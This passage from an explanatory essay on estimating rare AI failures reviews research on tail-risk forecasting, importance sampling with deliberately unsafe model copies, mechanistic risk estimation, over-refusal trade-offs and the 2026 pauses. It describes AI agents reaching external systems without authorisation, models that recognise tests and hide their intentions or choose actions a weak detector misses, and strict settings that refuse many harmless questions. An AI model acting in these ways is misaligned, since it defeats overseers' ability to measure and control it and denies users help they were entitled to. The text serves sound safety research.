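The method needs far fewer queries than the rule of three, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked that assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the linear trend to continue to billions of queries, but nobody can check it at that scale.

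### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace the error to three sources. Random selection of test queries affects the forecast for every model, and at the usual settings it tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when the riskiest kind of query is rare and the test set contains none of it. The line then describes only the other queries, so the forecast may be far too low. A better forecasting method would not help if the common queries carry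 no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test part and a large part that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure its squared error on the riskiest queries in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

Training can make a forecast of disaster more accurate by making the disaster more likely. Training with no protection against this, and with one fixed split of the queries, reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets each query influence the training only in the direction that would lower the risk of failure on that query.

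They tested this on a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks on the model. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. Training on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new passwords by a factor of about 60, which made a typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowered the risk scores, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

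But ordinary safety training also cut the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as much as the new method did. In this test, a developer who only wanted fewer leaks would have gained nothing from forecastability. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training reduced it by a factor of 15. After a further statistical correction, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

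On the toxic prompts, the first attempts at both kinds of training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The training requires a deployment-sized set of queries that already includes the rare, risky kind. It can prepare a model to protect a new password against attacks the developer knows how to generate. I doubt it would help with a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new query sets of the same kinds they had trained on, and the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters.

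### Sampling from a less safe copy

Both methods above need the elicitation probability of each query, which takes a lot of computation to measure when it is low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse such requests. When the researchers took one answer to each question, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

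They avoid most of this sampling by making an unsafe copy of the model and correcting for the difference, a technique called *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the probability that the original gives answer x to a question, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe copy does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The researchers draw k answers from the copy and calculate

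estimate = (1/k) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)].

An answer that the copy gives a thousand times as often as the original therefore counts for only a thousandth.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the copy gives the same harmful answers half the time, making each one 5,000 times as likely. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4 per cent of that estimate. With 500 answers from the original, the researcher would see no harm 95 per cent of the time and would estimate zero. The other 5 per cent of the time, the estimate would be at least twenty times too high.

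Angell and colleagues make the copy by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference to its activity while it writes. They also bring the copy closer to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the questions to choose the strength of each change, then use one copy for all the questions.

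Real copies are less convenient than the one in the example because the weights vary greatly between answers. Angell and colleagues report that they matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including when they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The researchers' comparison is weak when harmful answers are rare. They drew 10,000 ordinary samples per question. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, that many samples will contain one on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. They left out the questions for which they found none. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, and ordinary sampling cannot confirm them.

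The estimate can fail if the copy doesn't misbehave in the same ways as the original. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are in a style that the copy almost never uses. Most runs would then miss that half and give a figure that is too low, with no sign of the error in the data. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial model. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. The danger would be much greater with an agent that can move money than with a model that gives rude answers.

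Even an accurate estimate for one question may not hold when the question is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without adversarial intent. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

They then used 30 per cent of the reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same questions. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would be harder.

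### Estimates without a failing example

Sampling from an unsafe copy still requires someone to produce a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe from a network's internal structure, even when nobody can find an input that causes one.

Researchers might be able to estimate how likely a model is to fail without finding an input that makes it fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example using a hash function, which turns any input into an apparently random string of bits. Suppose a model fails only when the first 60 bits of the input's hash are all zero. Finding such an input would take about 10^18 attempts, but anyone who understood the rule could put the probability at 1/2^60 without finding one.

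The proposal combines the model with a *catastrophe detector*, a second network that returns 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. Researchers choose a distribution of inputs and describe it approximately, for example by its averages and correlations. They calculate how the first layer of the combined network would change that description, then the second layer, and so on. The description of the last layer includes an estimated probability that the output is 1, which is the probability of a catastrophic action.

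The approximations cause most of the difficulty. Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when 20 features are active together, and each is active 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities, which assumes the features are independent, gives 10⁻⁴⁰. If one cause activates all 20, the true probability is 1 per cent.

The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example against its own layer-by-layer method. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, but the method treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates the chance of agreement at 50 per cent. The center calls the method fundamentally flawed for this and another reason, and presents the method only as a simple illustration of the problem. It also accepts that accurate estimates for every possible network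 are computationally infeasible, and hopes for estimates good enough to detect a model that causes harm on purpose.

Wu and Hilton tested two families of methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models, using outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. One family searched for inputs that produced the output and then applied importance sampling. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The best-known extrapolation method splits each activation into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs yield 100 million combinations. Both families did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

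In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the searches often return zero for the rarest outputs because they find no input that produces them. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability because it treats the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu propose *splitting*, which turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Their algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to the rare output, changes them randomly, and repeats the selection. It then multiplies together the fractions kept in each round.

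When the scoring penalised high and low estimates about equally, splitting beat recombination on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When the scoring penalised low estimates much more heavily, recombination could win because it tended to overestimate. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination. A company that divides a budget by expected harm, as in the section on safety goals, would do better with the less biased estimate, since exaggerating one risk takes money from the others.

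The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on finding methods that beat random sampling. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes its conjecture that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports the first clear success, on simple networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also sometimes estimated the probability of rare events to within 30 per cent, even when it was 100 times too low for sampling to detect with the same amount of computation.

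However, the algorithm relies on these networks being untrained, because it ignores the correlations that training creates. In *AlgZoo*, the center writes that merely matching sampling on one trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. A developer releasing a model this year therefore can't use the approach.

### Where the estimates break down

All of these estimates assume a particular distribution of queries, and real use may have a different one. A kind of query that accounts for one in a billion queries during testing could account for one in a million when the product reaches a new country, which would increase its contribution to the risk a thousandfold. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest queries, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the test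 prompts in the password game from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the original forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch fixed the forecast, but only because they had samples from both groups.

An attacker deliberately changes the distribution of queries. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. They can also try many wordings and repeat only the most promising. Jones and colleagues' simulated attackers did neither, since they wrote all their queries in advance and didn't learn from the model's replies. The forecasts therefore suit a safety goal, and could support a security goal only if the developer knew how real attackers search.

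The model may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, in which case three million clean tests show only how it behaves when tested. The Alignment Research Center's proposal is partly a response to this problem. A model that hides its intentions will occasionally mistake a test for real use, and estimating the small probability of this could reveal the model even if no test catches it. The center also describes a model that causes harm at random, without needing to recognise tests. If it did so once in ten million queries, a million tests would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, while a billion queries in use would cause about a hundred harms.

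A judge has to decide which answers count as failures, and when failures are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the true rate of harm is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 101 in a million, of which about 100 are false alarms. Missed failures distort the estimate less if they are random, because a judge that misses half of them only halves it. But if a judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal it. A capable model might deliberately choose actions that a weaker detector can't recognise, which would also defeat the center's method. Disagreement about what is harmful causes further errors, which a later section covers.

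### Incidents, near misses and quiet years

After release, the developer also learns from what happens, but ten years without a disaster would barely distinguish System B from a version ten times as dangerous. System B has a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the more dangerous version would still have a 90 per cent chance.

*Bayes' rule* gives the exact size of the effect. The engineers of the new version of B, in the section on safety goals, saw a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would raise the yearly probability of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 91 in 10,000. With the flaw, ten years without a disaster have a probability of 0.9909^10 = 0.913. Without it, the figure is 0.9999^10 = 0.999. The new probability of a flaw is

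(0.1 × 0.913)/(0.1 × 0.913 + 0.9 × 0.999) = 0.092.

It was 10 per cent before and is now 9.2 per cent. Expected harm falls from 500 units a year to about 465.

*Near misses*, in which a disaster begins but something stops it, can be much more informative. Suppose they are ten times as likely as disasters in any year, whether or not the flaw exists. Their yearly probability is then 9.1 per cent with the flaw and 0.1 per cent without it, so a year with a near miss is 91 times as likely if the flaw exists. The table applies Bayes' rule to several possible records, assuming that disasters and near misses occur independently.

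| Record | Chance of the flaw | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 500 |
| Ten years without a disaster, near misses not recorded | 9.2% | 465 |
| Ten years without a disaster or a near miss | 3.8% | 221 |
| Ten years without a disaster, near miss in one of them | 80% | 3,640 |

One near miss raises the company's estimate of expected harm more than sevenfold, even if it has had no disasters in ten years. If the company records near misses and finds none in that time, its estimate falls by more than half, compared with 7 per cent if it counts only disasters.

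The result depends on how much more common near misses are when the flaw exists, and the engineers have to judge that from how the system works. An event that was equally likely with or without the flaw would leave the estimate unchanged. If the owner repairs the flaw after a near miss, the figure of 3,640 applies to the system before the repair. The estimate also depends on someone noticing and reporting near misses. If staff expect punishment for reporting them, the log will be empty whether or not any occurred, and the owner should use the figure of 465 rather than 221.

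## When avoiding incidents and reducing harm conflict

Suppose the email company stops its assistant from sending attachments so that it can never leak one. The assistant used to leak ten a year and now leaks none. But customers now send 20,000 files a year by hand and pick the wrong recipient once in a thousand times. That makes 20 leaks a year, twice as many as before, but none of them appear in the company's incident log.

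More generally, suppose a measure prevents a incidents of severity s, but leads people to do n things another way, each with an extra chance r of a harm of severity v. Expected harm then changes by

n × r × v − a × s.

The company can read a × s off its own records. The other term is scattered over other people's records, or nobody records it.

Reducing average harm can go wrong in the opposite way. A buyer who replaces System A with System B halves expected harm but also introduces a way to cause a disaster, and the average will probably look excellent until somebody discovers that weakness.

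### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some of them drove instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance. Gigerenzer (2004), in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, used federal transport data to estimate that this led to 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Sivak and Flannagan projected the trend in road deaths from January to August forward and estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the same three months. The estimates differ so much because each depends on a guess about how many people would have died on the roads anyway.

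*An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer, doubts that his study could test his explanation. National totals show that people flew less, that they drove more and that road deaths rose, but not that the additional victims would otherwise have flown. State figures partly answer this objection, since deaths rose more in states where driving rose more. But deaths per mile also rose, by about 4 per cent, which extra miles alone do not explain.

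When people avoid something they fear, the resulting harm depends as much on what they do instead as on the fear itself. After bombers attacked trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths did not increase.

Fear of an incident caused this shift, but a precaution can cause a similar shift. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) found this in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, where they studied the screening of checked baggage for explosives. American airports introduced the screening at different times, so the researchers could compare airports that had started with airports that had not. Connecting passengers provided a natural control group because nobody screened their bags a second time.

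Baggage screening cut the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6 per cent, and by about 9 per cent at the fifty busiest airports. On short trips from those airports, where driving is easiest, the number fell by about 16 per cent. The number of connecting passengers did not change, which is good evidence that screening, rather than a general reluctance to fly, kept people away.

The estimate of deaths is much rougher. Blalock and colleagues calculated that travellers gave up 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, with 2.7 flights per trip. In other work they had found about 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer boardings, so

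3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 129 deaths.

That calculation applies the drop to all of the quarter's passengers, although more than 150 of the 429 airports had not begun screening bags by late November. The figure of 129 therefore better fits a quarter in which every airport screened bags than the last quarter of 2002. Blalock and colleagues also expected passengers to return as airports made screening faster.

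If the loss continued at that rate, and each airliner bombing killed 200 people, screening would have to prevent between two and three bombings a year to prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody knows how many it prevents. An agency that counts only bombings would never have to make this comparison, because 129 deaths are about 1 per cent of American road deaths in a quarter, and nobody can identify which of those deaths screening caused.

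### The cockpit door and other design conflicts

After the same attacks, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that intruders could not force. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Recordings captured the door buzzer, calls on the intercom and what sounded like violent blows on the door. The door held, and the plane crashed, killing all 150 people on board.

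BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, concluded that regulators wrote the rules for the cockpit door assuming that threats would come from outside. They had planned for a pilot falling ill, but had not fully considered that a pilot, who has the most access, might crash the plane deliberately.

European regulators then recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this might help, but warned that letting another person in could create new security risks, and noted that pilots had killed themselves in flight even with a colleague beside them. It also considered a fingerprint lock, a key for the pilot who leaves, and a door placed behind the lavatory so that pilots would not have to go through it to use the toilet. It recommended none of these three changes because it judged that they weakened security or added cost for little benefit, and that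 an attack in flight was a greater threat than another crash like this one.

BEA therefore defended a security device by comparing expected harms. The comparison is hard to check because the door's failure is documented, with 150 victims, while any hijacker it deterred left no record. With baggage screening, by contrast, nobody could see the harm.

Safety and security engineers disagree about many ordinary design decisions for similar reasons. Menon and Vidalis list several examples in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*.

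| Decision | Usual advice for preventing accidents | Usual advice for stopping attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Recheck the system before installing it | Install it quickly |
| Backup parts of different designs | Use them, so that one fault can't disable everything | Beware of them, since every supplier is another way in |
| Compromised component | Bring the larger system to a safe state first | Isolate the component or switch it off |
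| Newly discovered weakness | Share what happened widely | Limit the details, so that attackers don't learn them |
| Incident in progress | Stop it as soon as possible | Sometimes let it run, to protect more valuable assets or study the attacker |

Comparing expected harm can settle some of these conflicts. Suppose an unchecked update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that would cost $1 million, and checking it takes ten days. Checking reduces expected harm by about $10,000. If attackers have a 0.2 per cent chance each day of exploiting the old version, and an attack would also cost $1 million, the delay adds about $20,000 in expected harm, so the company should install the update now. At 0.05 per cent a day, the delay adds only about $5,000, so the company should check first. However, the daily figure is a guess about what attackers will do, and it may jump on the day the weakness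 becomes public.

Menon and Vidalis instead recommend *defence in depth*, or several overlapping protections. A company could disconnect the system from outside networks while it waits for the check. This works where there is room to add another layer, but an airliner, for example, has little room for a second door.

### Automated cars

Waiting for nearly perfect automated cars avoids crashes that would make the news, but lets ordinary crashes by human drivers continue. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this trade-off in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them.

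In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

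The model assumes that cars improve mainly by driving. If developers could improve them as quickly without putting many on the road, waiting would do much less harm, but Kalra and Groves thought such improvement implausible. The timetable was too optimistic, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a company in the industry and said this had not influenced the work.

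Kalra did not recommend introducing self-driving cars as soon as they were slightly better than human drivers. She feared that a public backlash against one crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than a delay would. If so, avoiding a conspicuous incident may be the way to reduce total harm.

Real crash data have since replaced some of these assumptions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared automated cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. They started with 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that a raw comparison would have been unfair because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The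 researchers estimated that only 159 of the 736 crashes (22 per cent) would normally have been reported to the police.

Only the robotaxi company Waymo had supplied its mileage. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, chance could easily shift Waymo's rate by a quarter, which is far too little to close the gap. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

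Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. Part of this difference may come from empty cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the crashes Jang studied that involved automated cars, compared with 66 per cent of those that involved human drivers. Counting only automated cars with passengers raises the 28 per cent to 44 per cent, which removes about two-fifths of the gap. Harm per passenger trip would be a fairer measure, because an empty car has no passengers to injure but also transports nobody.

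Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it needs no mileage data and can cover every company that files federal crash reports. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was 23 to 46 per cent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19 to 56 per cent as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it.

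These findings do not measure how often the cars crash. A language model classified the crash types with only about 74 per cent accuracy. Jang's checks suggest that the model's errors make the single-vehicle result look weaker than it is, while the result for turning crashes is less reliable. The data also come mainly from Waymo, which was involved in 455 of the 456 crashes that meet the strictest definition of "driverless".

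Neither study settles whether self-driving cars reduce deaths, because at the average American rate, 50 million miles of human driving would result in only about half a death. An average over those miles also can't rule out a fault that affects every car at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet share software, so a bad update or an intruder could cause hundreds of crashes in a day. A regulator could reasonably welcome the lower crash rate and still require protection against fleet-wide failures.

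Regulators have sometimes acted on a single crash. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash, so the suspension may not have been only the backlash that Kalra feared. If a company misreports one crash, regulators have reason to distrust the rest of its record and revise their estimate of its risk.

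Nobody outside Cruise could calculate that estimate properly. The company accounted for 50 of the 159 crashes in the IIHS study, but the researchers had no mileage data for it. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but generally not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring.

Without the number of miles driven, even the direction of a trend is unclear. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the monthly number of recorded incidents with automated vehicles rises very slightly over time, while the number per million miles falls. Neither trend is statistically distinguishable from no change, so the data don't show that safety is getting worse or better.

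Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Companies can also be cautious, as when Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data showed no such incident in Phoenix. The crash record would look the same whether the pause prevented a serious crash or sent passengers back to more dangerous human drivers.

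### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can avoid harmful answers by refusing more questions, but some of those questions will be harmless. Researchers call refusing harmless questions *over-refusal*, and they usually test for it with innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Researchers can use these tests to compare models, but the results overstate how often a model refuses ordinary users, because the questions were chosen as ones models were likely to refuse.

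Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a year about medicines, and 1,000 of them come from people who would use the answer to hurt someone. Its developer can choose between two settings.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous questions it refuses | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless questions it refuses | 1% | 10% |
| Dangerous questions it answers | 200 | 50 |
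| Harmless questions it refuses | 9,990 | 99,900 |

An incident log shows only the third row, where the strict setting is four times better. The strict setting prevents 150 dangerous answers but refuses 89,910 more harmless questions, or about 600 for each dangerous answer it prevents.

Which setting causes less harm depends on what happens after a refusal. If most people lose a minute and look elsewhere, the strict setting is probably better. But some may be asking whether two drugs are safe to take together. If more than about one refusal in 600 leads to harm as serious as that from a dangerous answer, the strict setting causes more harm than it prevents. The developer would almost never hear about that harm, because a patient who takes the wrong dose after a refusal has no harmful reply to report.

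The benefit of refusing is also uncertain, because a refusal prevents harm only if the person can't easily get the same answer elsewhere. This favours a strict policy on rare and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a toxin, and a lenient one on facts printed on a product's packaging. A developer can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals by improving the model's judgement, whereas moving the refusal threshold reduces one but increases the other.

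### Safety measures that only postpone failure

In the examples so far, a precaution moves harm to another place. A precaution could also delay a failure until it would do more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this possibility in *AI Safety* to argue against many AI safety measures.

*Security versus Safety* describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her means she will likely die instead of breaking a few bones. The paper's argument about AI has the same four premises.

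1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

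We should therefore not adopt the measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because neither helps anything become more dangerous.

A small model shows how the premises work together. Suppose the chance of failure is h in every year that has not yet had one. Damage is 1 unit in the first year and grows by a factor g each year. Failure is then certain in the long run, and its expected damage is

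h / (1 − (1 − h) × g), as long as (1 − h) × g is below 1.

If damage grows by 10 per cent a year and the annual chance of failure, h, is 20 per cent, the expected damage is 1.67. A safety measure that lowers h to 15 per cent raises the expected damage to 2.31. Failure becomes less likely in any given year, but the first failure comes later on average, when it does more damage.

One objection is that failure isn't certain. Suppose safety research halves the yearly chance of failure every year, starting from 20 per cent. The chance that a failure ever happens is then 35 per cent, and expected damage falls to 0.38. The conclusion depends on whether the yearly risk falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in damage.

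Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will. Every safeguard depends on people and devices with limited reliability, a problem they call *bottlenecking*. Safety also requires precision that destruction doesn't, so each further improvement is harder than the last. They argue that using AI for protection would not remove the danger, because its powers to protect and to harm would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough. In the model, these objections mean that the annual risk h has a minimum above zero. If h can never fall below 1 per cent, failure is certain again in the long run.

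That is a serious possibility, but difficulty alone doesn't establish the premise. Commercial aircraft carry more people than they did in the 1950s, so a crash can kill more of them, yet crashes per flight have fallen much faster than aircraft have grown. Damage also has a limit. If the worst failure kills everyone, then once AI can do that, postponing the failure gives people more years to live without adding deaths. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum would restrict the argument, but suggest that AI could do worse things than kill us.

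Another reply is that delay gives researchers time to find flaws, study near misses and build better controls. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety makes one climb worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb. But this assumes that the premises stay true each time. If what researchers learn sufficiently lowers the chance of failure, or the damage it does, the first or second premise becomes false for the next system. Cappelen and colleagues' stronger point is that institutions may learn more slowly than AI improves. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of failure.

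The argument also covers only the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. If we save the village, the first successful attack will be larger, but we should obviously save it if the other attacks will happen anyway. Letting AI fail early would help only if the early failure stopped or changed what came next, for example by frightening people into abandoning dangerous research. So the argument against safety measures depends on people learning from a small disaster, and it is strange to rely on that while doubting that they can learn from anything milder.

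Measures that limit damage, like a net under the climber, challenge the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these measures may also change when failures happen. If damage is the square of the year in which failure occurs, a certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The arithmetic is correct, but a net that also halved the damage would reduce that average to 62.5, which is less than 100.

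The third premise is true of a measure that lets developers build stronger systems before anything goes wrong, but not of a pause in which AI doesn't become more powerful, because such a pause delays the failure without making it worse. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research as a possible consequence of their view.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers faced these questions in practice in 2026. Between July and September, the public learned of incidents in which AI agents had reached external systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training or testing.

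One explanation is that the companies wanted to avoid another incident. Developers can't tolerate unauthorised access at any ordinary rate, because it breaks the law and involves people who never agreed to take part. A pause immediately prevents more such events, and outsiders can see it. Its downsides, such as delayed medical research or customers moving to a less careful competitor, don't appear in incident reports. If fear of regulators and headlines drove the decision, the companies would have paused even after an incident from which they learned nothing new about their systems.

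The other explanation is that the companies learned something from the incidents. In the example of the new System B, one near miss raised the estimate of expected harm from 500 units a year to 3,640. A two-week pause would avoid about 19 units of harm at the first estimate and 140 at the second. If the pause would also lose 100 units of benefits, the owner should pause after the near miss but not before. The case for pausing is stronger if engineers use the time to find and repair the flaw, because expected harm then falls to 50 units a year.

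Both explanations predict a pause, so the pause itself is weak evidence for either, and its details are more informative. A company that had revised its estimate would also stop activities that share the suspected flaw but have not yet caused an incident. It would resume when new safeguards or tests had lowered the estimate, and it would respond to a private warning as it would to a public scandal. A company that mainly wanted to avoid incidents would stop whatever had attracted attention and resume when the attention faded.

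The pauses covered only some work, which suggests that the developers were not following the strictest form of incident avoidance. To ensure that no agent ever reached an outside system without permission, a developer would have to stop every agent that could. Partial pauses fit better with a revised estimate of risk, although they would also suit a company that wanted to show concern without disrupting its work too much. Avoiding incidents and reducing expected harm can also call for the same action, for the reason Kalra gave about cars. If one more incident could lead governments to stop useful work along with dangerous work, preventing it reduces expected harm even if the incident itself would do little damage.

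Pausing tests is harder to justify than pausing training, because tests reveal flaws while few people depend on the system. If a test is badly isolated and could harm outsiders, it makes sense to stop it until engineers have repaired the isolation. But if a developer cancels tests and still releases the model on the original date, it will record fewer incidents during testing, and its customers will run into flaws that the tests could have revealed.

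## Who decides what counts as harm

In the section on safety goals, the email company's table had a dollar figure for each kind of failure. Someone had to choose those failures and figures before calculating the expected harm. The mean, VaR, CVaR and maximum loss all require a list of undesired outcomes and a severity for each. People choose both, and two people who agree on every fact about a system can still choose differently.

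If a new panel scores each of System A's small harms at 0.4 instead of 1, A's expected harm falls from 1,000 to 400. That is below B's 500, so A now looks safer even though neither system has changed. If the mistakes fall below the harm threshold, A has no risk, as the section on safety goals showed.

A makes 1,000 mistakes a year and B causes 0.001 disasters a year, so their expected harms are equal if one disaster is a million times as bad as one mistake. It is 500,000 times as bad under the original scores and 1.25 million times as bad under the new panel's. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show which figure is right.

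Some measures are more sensitive to disagreement about these scores than others. The table shows how high the score for each of A's mistakes must be before B looks better, if the disaster's severity stays at 500,000.

| Measure of yearly harm | B looks better if each of A's mistakes scores above |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 50 |
| Maximum loss | 500 |

A buyer who uses CVaR at 0.95 would choose A whether the score was 0.4 or 1, but would switch to B if someone persuaded them that the disaster's severity was below 50,000.

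The panel also needs a rule for combining its members' scores. Suppose three-fifths of the members score each mistake at 0.2 and the rest at 1.2. With the mean score of 0.6, A's expected harm is 600, so averaging would favour B. But most members think A's expected harm is only 200, so a majority vote would favour A.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking harms by severity instead of measuring them. It cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, often rate the severity of the same incident differently because they lack information about it. People can probably agree on a ranking more easily than on numbers, but a ranking isn't enough to choose between A and B. Everyone would rank the disaster above the mistake, but the choice depends on how much worse the disaster is.

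### Losses that stakeholders define

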